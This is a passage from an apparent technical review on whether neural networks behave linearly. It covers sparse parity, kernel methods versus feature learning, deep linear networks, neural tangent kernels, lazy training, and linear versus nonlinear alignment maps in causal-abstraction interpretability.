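During most of a typical run, the loss and accuracy hardly changed, and then both improved abruptly. The weights on the relevant bits were growing throughout, much like the small weights in the product model of Nam and colleagues. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests that the network was not trying combinations at random, since random search sometimes succeeds early by luck.

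Sparse parity is still hard for gradient descent. With any network and a constant level of noise, the number of computational steps has to grow roughly as d, the number of bits, raised to a power proportional to k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn from about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, using gradient descent that keeps only the sign of each gradient. For three bits out of 100, that is around 10,000 examples, compared with 161,700 candidates for a kernel. On uniformly random bits, the saving is roughly a factor of d, which is considerable but does not make an otherwise impossible problem possible.

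The gap between neural networks and linear methods can widen when the inputs are not uniform. Daniely and Malach (2020) proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn sparse parities efficiently under certain input distributions, while linear methods cannot.

### Separations beyond parity

The labels can also help a network find the relevant bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets that combine a simple signal with a small, more complex one built from it. In their hard case, the target has k outputs, each equal to a different hidden bit of the input plus a small multiple α of the product of all k bits. A network that learns the simple part first has identified the relevant bits, so it only has to learn their product. A kernel method fits both parts at once, so it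 has to allow for every possible product.

They proved that a three-layer residual network, trained by gradient descent, reaches a squared error of α^3.9. If the network needs N examples to do this, any kernel method given on the order of N^(k/2) examples still has an error of at least α² on at least 99% of these targets. The guarantee for the network holds for any distribution of inputs, and the limit on kernels holds for certain simple ones, including uniform random bits. The theorem requires α to be small and does not guarantee that the network's error falls below about α⁴. Kernels fail only on the small product term and can learn the simple part well.

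Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. They considered every kernel that stays the same when the inputs are rotated, including the tangent kernel of any fully connected network with the usual random initialization. If the number of examples is somewhat below d^(ℓ+1), such a kernel can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. For example, the target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, but the kernel does no better than predicting zero until it has close to d³ examples, or about a million in 100 dimensions.

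The result holds for each fixed target, not just the worst one, though it is exact only as d grows. It does not cover convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because their kernels depend on the orientation of the input.

If the target is a single neuron σ(w·x) with d inputs, gradient descent on a one-neuron network can learn it from about d log d examples, while the error of a rotation-invariant kernel stays above some fixed level for any number of examples polynomial in d. Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved a related result in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* for almost any kind of random feature, including whole networks with random weights. For Gaussian inputs, there is a ReLU neuron that a linear combination of such features can match to within a squared error of 1/50 only if the number of features, or the size of their coefficients,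 is exponential in d.

The proof combines many ReLU neurons into a wave that oscillates along one direction of the input. Any fixed function has almost no correlation with such waves in most directions, so random features can't approximate most of the waves without very many features or very large weights. If random features could approximate every neuron within those limits, they could approximate the waves too, so there must be some neuron they can't approximate.

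However, this neuron is unusually steep. Its weight vector has length d³, or a million in 100 dimensions, so a squared error of 1/50 is a very strict requirement. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem also includes a bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, and they note that proofs that gradient descent can learn a single neuron usually leave it out. They still conclude that random features cannot fully explain why neural networks work.

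### Whether natural tasks have this structure

Parities and steep neurons are artificial, so a defender of linear approximations can fairly ask whether anything similar occurs in real data. Ghorbani and colleagues took up this question a year later in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), because kernels were doing almost as well as networks on several standard datasets despite the theorems. They traced the difference between the theorems and these results to how the inputs vary.

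Suppose the label depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along each of those directions as along the others. A kernel then needs roughly D^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, where the effective dimension D is the larger of d₀ and d/r². With 1,024 dimensions, 16 relevant directions and equal variance in every direction, a quadratic target requires about a million examples. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension falls to 16 and about 256 examples are enough. The higher variance makes the relevant directions stand out in the inputs, so it takes fewer examples to distinguish them from the rest.

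Photographs are closer to the second case, because most of their variation is in broad patterns of light and dark (the low spatial frequencies), which also largely determine what the picture shows. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, two-layer networks and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, so that the inputs varied more evenly in all directions. The kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the networks' fell much less. The same happened when they replaced the broad patterns with noise, on Fashion-MNIST and with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

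These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they also show that kernels do well on some natural tasks until someone alters the data. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a much larger gap on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, where a residual network reached 96% accuracy, a tangent kernel 77% and a random-feature kernel 85%. However, the network was one of the best of its time and the kernels were derived from different architectures, so feature learning may not account for all of the gap. Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language processing or writing programs contain subtasks like sparse parity.

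### Tasks on which the linearized network wins

Feature learning can also make a network worse. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) compared several networks with their own linearizations on tasks that used the same CIFAR-10 images but different labels. A kernel's eigenfunctions can be ranked by how many examples the kernel needs to learn them. The researchers computed this ranking for each network's tangent kernel at initialization, then labelled each image by the sign of a chosen eigenfunction on that image.

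Those of these tasks that were harder for the networks were also harder for their linearizations, but the linearizations were much more accurate. The networks did worse because their kernels aligned with the training labels during training. This let the networks fit the labels quickly, but on these tasks it also led to overfitting.

To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a new linear model from the tangent kernel of a fully trained network. The new model fitted the training labels faster than the original linearization did, but its test accuracy was far lower and close to the network's own. Training the network for even a few passes through the data before linearizing it caused most of this drop in accuracy.

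The networks did better when the labels instead depended on which side of a flat boundary an image fell, even though the researchers had chosen the boundaries to suit the tangent kernel. Some networks also did much better at separating five of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, but mainly when they had many training images. With few images, a network can fit the labels without moving far from its starting weights, so its linearization remains fairly accurate.

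Eigenfunctions of the starting kernel favour a linearized model about as strongly as sparse parity works against it, and neither is a natural task. Together they show that learning features doesn't always help and that fixed features aren't always good enough. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest asking which properties of the standard tasks let networks adapt to them so well.

### The parallel claim about representations

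In 2024 Lewis Smith, and separately Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, similarly argued that describing what a trained network represents as a list of features, each with one fixed direction, may miss useful structure that is curved, relational or dependent on context. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same three concepts, so adding up one direction for each concept gives the same vector for both sentences. The network has to represent who bit whom in some other way.

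## The view that linear models are a test, not a description

A linear model can be useful even if real networks are not linear. Some researchers study linear models because they can solve them, much as physicists learn from the exact solution of the hydrogen atom although most atoms are more complicated. Others use only linear tools because more flexible ones would fit almost anything. Neither practice depends on Millidge's claim that trained networks are nearly linear.

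### Linear problems as a first test

In *The Linearization Principle*, a blog post on reinforcement learning, Recht (2018) argued that if an algorithm "does crazy things when restricted to linear models", it will do them on complex nonlinear models too. Recht compared this to the relationship between two logic problems. 2SAT asks whether a set of conditions, each on two true-or-false variables, can all hold at once, and computers can solve it quickly. 3SAT has three variables per condition, and most computer scientists believe it is much harder. Solving 2SAT is no evidence that an algorithm can solve 3SAT, but a supposed 3SAT solver that takes exponential time on 2SAT must be flawed.

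Passing the linear test is weak evidence that a method will work on neural networks. Gradient descent reliably solves linear least-squares problems, but Recht notes that it is easy to find neural networks on which it doesn't efficiently reach even a local minimum.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Recht and four colleagues had found that it gave higher test error than ordinary gradient descent. To find out why, they studied linear models with more weights than data points, where they could calculate exactly which solution Adam reaches. They constructed data on which gradient descent classifies new examples perfectly, while Adam does no better than guessing.

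For example, suppose 60 training examples have the label +1 and 40 have the label −1. The first input equals the label, and the second and third inputs are always 1. Each example also has private inputs that equal 1 for that example alone, one if its label is +1 and five if it is −1. When all the weights start at zero, Adam's division makes them change at the same rate, and they all end at 1/4 or −1/4, which fits the training data exactly. The weights on a new example's private inputs are still zero, so its output is (label + 2)/4. This is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, so the model classifies both as positive. Gradient descent also fits the training data exactly, but it ends with a weight of about 0.97 on the first input and 0.01 on each of the next two, so it classifies every new example correctly.

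This is a real weakness, but it did not settle whether to use Adam. Simon notes that adaptive methods such as Adam consistently outperform plain gradient descent when training large language models, and lists why as an open question. Recht's principle can show a way for a method to fail, but not that it will fail on a particular task.

Linear models can also show that a puzzle is not specific to deep learning. Neural networks can fit random labels, yet they generalize well when the labels are real. Recht points out that a linear model with more weights than data points can do both. It generalizes when its margin, the distance between the data and the boundary separating the classes, is large. For reinforcement learning, Recht proposed the linear quadratic regulator as the corresponding baseline.

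### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions. Its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns, because gradient descent adjusts two matrices that multiply each other, much like the two weights in f = ab.

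If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, what the network learns depends only on the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. In data about living things, for example, one mode might link the distinction between animals and plants to properties such as moving or having leaves.

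For suitable starting weights, the modes do not interact, and each behaves like the two-weight model with target s. Let a be the strength of the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to the output pattern. With very small steps, and time measured in units set by the learning rate, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

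If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The factor a² + b², the tangent kernel, equals 2u here, so learning speeds up as the output grows. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

This is a sigmoid curve, which stays low for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. While u is small, s − u is close to s, so u grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. A mode with twice the singular value therefore has twice the exponential growth rate and pulls ahead early. A mode reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). The table shows three modes that all start at 0.01.

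| Singular value | Time to half, two layers | Share learned when the strongest mode reaches half | Time to half, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 9% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 4% | 0.69 |

A one-layer model that starts from zero follows s(1 − e^(−t)), so at any moment it has learned the same share of every mode. Linearizing the two-layer network in its weights would also remove the order in which it learns the modes, because the factor 2u would stay at its starting value, which is the same for every mode. The two-layer network therefore learns the strongest modes first because its training is nonlinear, even though the network is linear in its input.

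Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula's curves reasonably well, even though their modes competed. A network with hyperbolic tangent activations also followed them reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the match for this nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

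### What the solvable models explain

Nam and colleagues argue that theorists should study models of this kind first, and prioritize nonlinear activation functions only after finding where the simpler models fail. One of their examples is emergence, in which a language model suddenly gains an ability as its size or training data increases. They studied a small-scale version, a two-layer ReLU network trained on many sparse parity problems at once, some much more frequent than others. The network learned the problems one after another. They modeled the network as a sum of terms aₖbₖgₖ(x), where gₖ is the k-th parity function. Once calibrated on the first problem, this model predicted when the network would learn the others as training time, data or network size increased.

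However, this model has the parity functions built in. The hard part of sparse parity is finding the relevant bits, so the model explains when the network learns each problem but not how it finds those bits.

Nam and colleagues also explain neural collapse, in which an image classifier's last-layer activations gather around one point for each class late in training. A linear network with small starting weights strengthens only the modes that correlate with the labels. Ten classes give at most ten such modes, so the activations end up in at most ten directions, however wide the layer is.

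Nam and colleagues' account of grokking is easier to test. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. In the linear model, training is lazy if the starting weights are large relative to the target, and Nam and colleagues interpret grokking as a late transition out of the lazy regime. If so, scaling down the network's output should shorten the delay. In experiments by other researchers, scaling down the output removed the delay, both for a small network on handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A linear network cannot do modular addition, so the linear model can't explain the solution that the transformer eventually finds, but it can be used to identify a setting that controls how long the transformer takes to find it.

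Nam and colleagues acknowledge that networks perform worse without activation functions and that some phenomena may require them. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) identifies such a case. It derives an exact theory of how linear representations form in a linear network, using a measure called abstraction, and then adds activation functions. The final level of abstraction stayed close to the linear prediction with erf, an S-shaped function, but differed greatly from it with ReLU. The linear theory is still a useful baseline for the ReLU network, because the gap between them measures the effect of ReLU.

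Simon includes deep linear networks in a broader research programme called learning mechanics. The programme aims to predict training from first principles using a few aggregate quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without tracking every molecule. One stated requirement is that a theory make clear where it breaks down. In this programme, theorists should also formalize the assumption that features are represented linearly and challenge it where necessary.

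According to Simon, deep linear networks reproduce sudden transitions during training and a strong dependence on the starting weights. With linearized networks, which are linear in the weights instead of the input, theorists can predict test error from the kernel and the data. These networks also reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models get larger. But they do not learn features, so predictions based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also avoid the nonconvex optimization problems of ordinary training. Researchers have solved a few special models that are nonlinear in both the input and the weights, but Simon says no unified framework has emerged.

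Some results from deep linear networks carry over exactly to nonlinear ones. In the two-weight model, a·da/dt equals b·db/dt, so a² − b² stays constant when the training steps are very small. The same is true of a ReLU unit with output b·ReLU(ax), because multiplying the output's derivative with respect to either weight by that weight gives the output itself. Simon recounts that researchers first found such conserved quantities in linear networks and later traced them to symmetries of the weights. In this case, multiplying the incoming weight by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Any network with this symmetry has the same conserved quantity, so applying the result to nonlinear networks doesn't depend on their learning curves resembling those of linear ones.

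### Linearity as a restraint on the analyst

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and restrict the tools they use to analyse it. Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver is the first or the second person named and answer with the other person. To test whether the model works this way, a researcher runs it on a similar sentence in which Juana is the giver. The researcher then copies the part of the activations thought to record the giver's position into the run on the original sentence. If the algorithm describes the model, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

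The relevant information is usually spread over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an alignment map. This is an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. Researchers often train the map to make the swaps succeed. If they do succeed, the researcher concludes that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Most researchers allow only linear maps, typically rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

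Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty without such a restriction. For any algorithm and any network, some invertible map makes every swap succeed, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
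- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their possible outputs in practice.

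The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. The activations determine the input, so the map can compute the variable's value, store it in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the inverse map can output activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

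The experiments used a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps located the result of each comparison in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. Accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first vector stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear maps were still not powerful enough.

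They also tested the sentence task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models of every size, which don't solve the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the model had learned anything, whereas a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

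Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network stores in some other way. A nonlinear map can find those variables, but its success may reflect its own computation rather than the network's. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and note that an earlier debate about probes produced remedies such as control tasks but never resolved the same trade-off. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. In the sentence task, the linear map closely matched the model's progress, which inclined them to think the representations were linear, but they could not justify that inference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model.

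Requiring alignment maps to be linear does not entirely remove the trade-off between flexibility and trustworthiness. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but allowing other linear transformations made such spurious pathways more likely.

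### Restraints other than linearity

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that linearity is only one possible restriction on alignment maps. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. Philosophers have responded by requiring that the parts of the system matched to the computation be natural ones, or that there be independent grounds for saying they represent something. Either requirement could also exclude contrived alignment maps.

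Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, because the map still allows a researcher to control the network in the way the algorithm specifies. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because an explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

For example, suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain different ones. One possible explanation is that the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the original answers.

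Linear maps have some support by this standard when applied to networks, since later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a task about whether a price lies between two numbers could be altered by changing the currency from dollars to lira. This shows that linear maps can be predictive, but it doesn't rule out other maps being predictive too. Geiger and colleagues expect that some networks will require more complex geometry, and that the right restriction may vary between kinds of system and task.

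Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a test of generalization could partly replace a linearity requirement. When they trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, its accuracy was low, so this test would have rejected the map without requiring it to be linear. But their nonlinear maps generalized to new examples similar to the training data, even for networks with random weights. A researcher who relies on generalization therefore still has to decide how much the test inputs should differ from the training inputs.

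## Whether training follows its linear approximation

If a network's derivatives with respect to its weights hardly change during training, a researcher can calculate the trained network's outputs without training it. Theorists proved in the late 2010s that these derivatives stay nearly constant in very wide networks under the usual scaling of the weights. Experiments have since found that they change substantially in most practical networks trained from scratch, often within the first few passes through the data.

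### The equation for the outputs

Let eᵢ be the error on training example i, meaning the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights w change at the rate

dw/dt = −(e₁∇f(x₁) + … + eₙ∇f(xₙ)),

where ∇f(x) is the vector of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights at input x. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at a rate equal to the inner product of ∇f(x) with dw/dt, so

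df(x)/dt = −(K(x, x₁)e₁ + … + K(x, xₙ)eₙ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, because the derivation doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. But K depends on the weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons K is hard to work with: it is a sum over every parameter (the largest networks have trillions), it changes during training, and it depends on the random starting weights.

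The approximation keeps K fixed, which makes the equation solvable. Suppose two training inputs have targets 4 and 2, and all outputs start at 0. Let K be 2 between each training input and itself, and 1 between the two. The sum of the errors (output minus target) then decays at rate 3, and their difference at rate 1. If a new input has a kernel value of 1.5 with each training input, its output changes at −1.5 times the sum of the errors. That sum starts at −6 and decays at rate 3, so the new output ends at 1.5 × 6/3 = 3.

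With more examples, the errors split into patterns, which are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each pattern shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, which belonged to a nearly constant pattern, and the next was 0.00108. A network with this kernel would correct its average output about 42 times as fast as it learned the next pattern.

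### Why the kernel freezes as width grows

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. A network made of m copies of the two-weight unit shows why. It has no activation function, and its output is

f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m)/√m.

Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1, with half of the products aᵢbᵢ equal to 1 and the other half equal to −1. The output is then 0 and the kernel is 2. To raise the output by 3, a gradient step adds 1.5bᵢ/√m to each aᵢ and 1.5aᵢ/√m to each bᵢ. The output becomes exactly 3, while the kernel grows by a fraction 2.25/m, which is 2.25% with 100 units and 0.0225% with 10,000. Each weight moves less in a wider network because more weights contribute to the output.

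Real networks behave similarly when they are wide enough. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of two widths for 200 steps, and the kernel grew visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that for small enough learning rates, the gap between a network's outputs and those of its linearization stays below a constant divided by the square root of the width throughout training. The kernel's change has the same upper bound, but in the paper's experiments it shrank faster than that bound, roughly in proportion to one over the width.

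The criterion of Chizat and colleagues applies to any smooth model, wide or not. It comes from comparing the fraction by which a small gradient step cuts the loss with the fraction by which it changes the model's derivatives with respect to its parameters. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way before these derivatives change much. For example, if training must raise f = ab by 3, a step that cuts the loss by 4% changes the derivatives by 3% when it starts from a = b = 1, but by only 0.03% when it starts from a = b = 10.

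The lazy-training criterion is the required change in output times the size of the second derivative, divided by the squared size of the first derivative. It was 1.5 and 0.015 for these two starts. For the square loss, half the criterion equals the change in the derivatives divided by the fall in the loss. A model can be made lazy on purpose by multiplying its output by a large constant α, which multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared first derivative by α². If the output starts near zero, the required change stays the same, so the criterion falls in proportion to 1/α. Chizat and colleagues concluded that laziness comes from the scale of the model and not from its number of weights as such.

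### How the scaling of the output decides the regime

In the example above, the kernel froze as the width grew because the output was a sum divided by √m. If the sum is divided by m instead, the derivatives are smaller, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m for the output to move at a normal speed. To raise the output by 3, each aᵢ now has to change by 1.5bᵢ and each bᵢ by 1.5aᵢ, however wide the network is.

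| Hidden units | Change in each weight, dividing by √m | Kernel growth, dividing by √m | Change in each weight, dividing by m | Kernel growth, dividing by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 2.25% | 1.5 | 225% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.0225% | 1.5 | 225% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000225% | 1.5 | 225% |

When the divisor is m, training also makes the units differ from one another. In units whose two weights initially had a product of 1, both weights grow to 2.5 in size, and in the others they shrink to 0.5. Training has strengthened the units that help with the task, which is a rudimentary form of feature learning. With the √m divisor and a million units, all the units barely change.

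Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings by training two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. As the networks became wider, the test error increased with the √m divisor but stayed close to zero with the m divisor.

For deeper networks, Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parameterization (μP) in 2021, which scales every layer's weights and learning rate so that all layers keep learning features at infinite width. According to Simon, it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. The theorems of Jacot and of Lee therefore describe one way of taking the limit, and size alone does not make a network lazy. A network of fixed size can also train in either regime. In an experiment that Simon reproduces, the weights of a network with 200 hidden units barely moved during training when its output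 was multiplied by 30, but grew and turned towards the directions that defined the task when it was multiplied by 0.1.

### Where the approximation has worked

Lee and colleagues compared networks with their linear approximations during training. They trained one network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, to tell horses from planes using 256 images. The linear approximation closely tracked its outputs, its loss and even individual weights. In another experiment, the approximation correctly predicted the mean and spread of the outputs across 100 networks that started from different random weights. Lee and colleagues also reported strong agreement for a very wide residual network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

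The agreement was weaker on larger datasets, but widening the network compensated for this. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, also noted that training of the residual network seems to have stopped at just under 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy was opening towards the end. The match therefore covers the part of training in which a linear approximation is most likely to hold.

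Tangent kernels have been most competitive on small datasets. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported in 2020 that a convolutional tangent kernel beat ResNet-34, a standard network, by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 640 training images. This fits what Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found, that networks can fit small datasets without moving far from their starting weights.

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that early in training, a two-layer network makes nearly the same predictions as a model that is linear in the inputs as well as the weights. (When the second layer is also trained, the simple model also uses the length of the input vector.) The theorem assumes inputs with many roughly independent coordinates. Two such inputs are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the angles between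 them fall in a narrow range. Over that range, the network's kernel at the start of training is close to a straight-line function of the inputs' inner product, as the kernel of an ordinary linear model is.

The network's width only has to be somewhat larger than the number of input dimensions, and the network may later leave the lazy regime. For well-behaved data, the network matches the linear model until the linear model has almost finished learning. On a parity of two or more random bits, the best linear prediction is close to zero, so a network covered by the theorem has learned almost nothing by then. This is consistent with the long plateau that Barak and colleagues observed before their networks solved sparse parity.

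The starting kernel can also predict which tasks will be hard, even when it mispredicts a network's accuracy on them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured a task's alignment with the kernel as the average of y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over pairs of images, where y is the label, 1 or −1. Alignment is high when the kernel is large for images with the same label and small or negative for images with different labels. On tasks with lower alignment, networks reached lower accuracy and took more steps to fit the training labels, and their weights moved further. These patterns held for both the eigenfunction tasks and the flat-boundary tasks described earlier, even though linearizing the networks helped on the first and hurt on the second.

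### The gap in accuracy on images

Chizat et al. and Samarin et al. both trained standard image classifiers and their linearizations on the same data. The ImageNet subset in the table consists of ten kinds of snake, which Samarin et al. chose because they are hard to tell apart.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Test accuracy, linearized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 93.2 |
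| LeNet, 60 times wider | Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet subset | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | ImageNet subset | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 56.7 |

At LeNet's ordinary width, the outputs of the network and its linearization diverged immediately, even on digits, where the linearized model did little better than a linear classifier applied to the pixels. Widening LeNet nearly closed the performance gap between the network and its linearization on digits, but a 13-point gap remained on CIFAR-10.

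These gaps overstate what feature learning contributes, because the linearized models also did badly on their own training data. The linearized ResNet-18 classified only 55% of its training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that many of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that gradient descent makes almost no progress on the corresponding patterns. A 2019 comparison by Arora and colleagues largely avoids this problem by solving for the infinite-width kernel's predictions directly. In that comparison, a 21-layer convolutional network reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the kernel of the same architecture reached 77.1%, a much smaller gap than those in the table.

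The gap between a network and its tangent kernel can also change with the amount of data. In 2022, Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran found realistic settings in which the test error of networks fell faster with additional data than that of their tangent kernels. Suppose a network's error is proportional to n^(−0.4) and a kernel's to n^(−0.2), where n is the number of examples. A hundredfold increase in data then divides the network's error by 6.3 and the kernel's by 2.5. With such a difference, a kernel that does well on a few hundred images may be far behind the network on a million.

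### How quickly the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, examined when the approximation breaks down. They trained image classifiers, mainly ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and recorded the tangent kernel during training. They also stopped ordinary training at various times, linearized the network at its current weights, and continued training the linearized version. If a network linearized late does better than one linearized early, ordinary training must have improved the kernel in between.

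Most of the kernel's change came early and rapidly. Within three or four passes through the data, the kernel outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. Over about the same period, the network reached the point from which copies can be trained separately and end up with no loss barrier between them. The kernel then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. Vyas and colleagues also found that it keeps changing through most of training.

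Fort and colleagues defined the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between their matrices, which ignores any change in overall size. In the two-weight model with a single input, the kernel is one number, so this distance is always zero, even when the kernel grows from 2 to 12.5 and the output rises by 75% more than the linearization predicts. To learn whether the linearization predicts the outputs, a researcher therefore also has to track the kernel's size or compare the outputs directly.

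Much of the change in direction is specific to the task. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on the 500th eigenfunction of its starting kernel, the kernel's alignment with that function rose far more than its alignment with any other eigenfunction they checked. This explains why the networks fitted these labels quickly, since the error along an eigenfunction shrinks faster when its eigenvalue is larger.

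### Practical predictions that failed

If large networks were nearly linear in their weights, engineers could use methods that work well on linear models. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested this in three areas.

Natural gradient descent uses the network's derivatives to adjust the direction and size of each step. Theorists had proved that it converges quickly if the Jacobian changes little within a certain distance of the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues expressed this condition as a number that must not exceed 1/2 for the guarantee to apply. The number exceeded 1/2 even for a two-layer network ten million units wide trained on 16 data points, and it was many orders of magnitude too large for a residual network trained on 400 images. In theory, the change in the two-layer network's Jacobian is proportional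 to the width to the power −1/6, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though, so natural gradient descent might still converge quickly when it fails.

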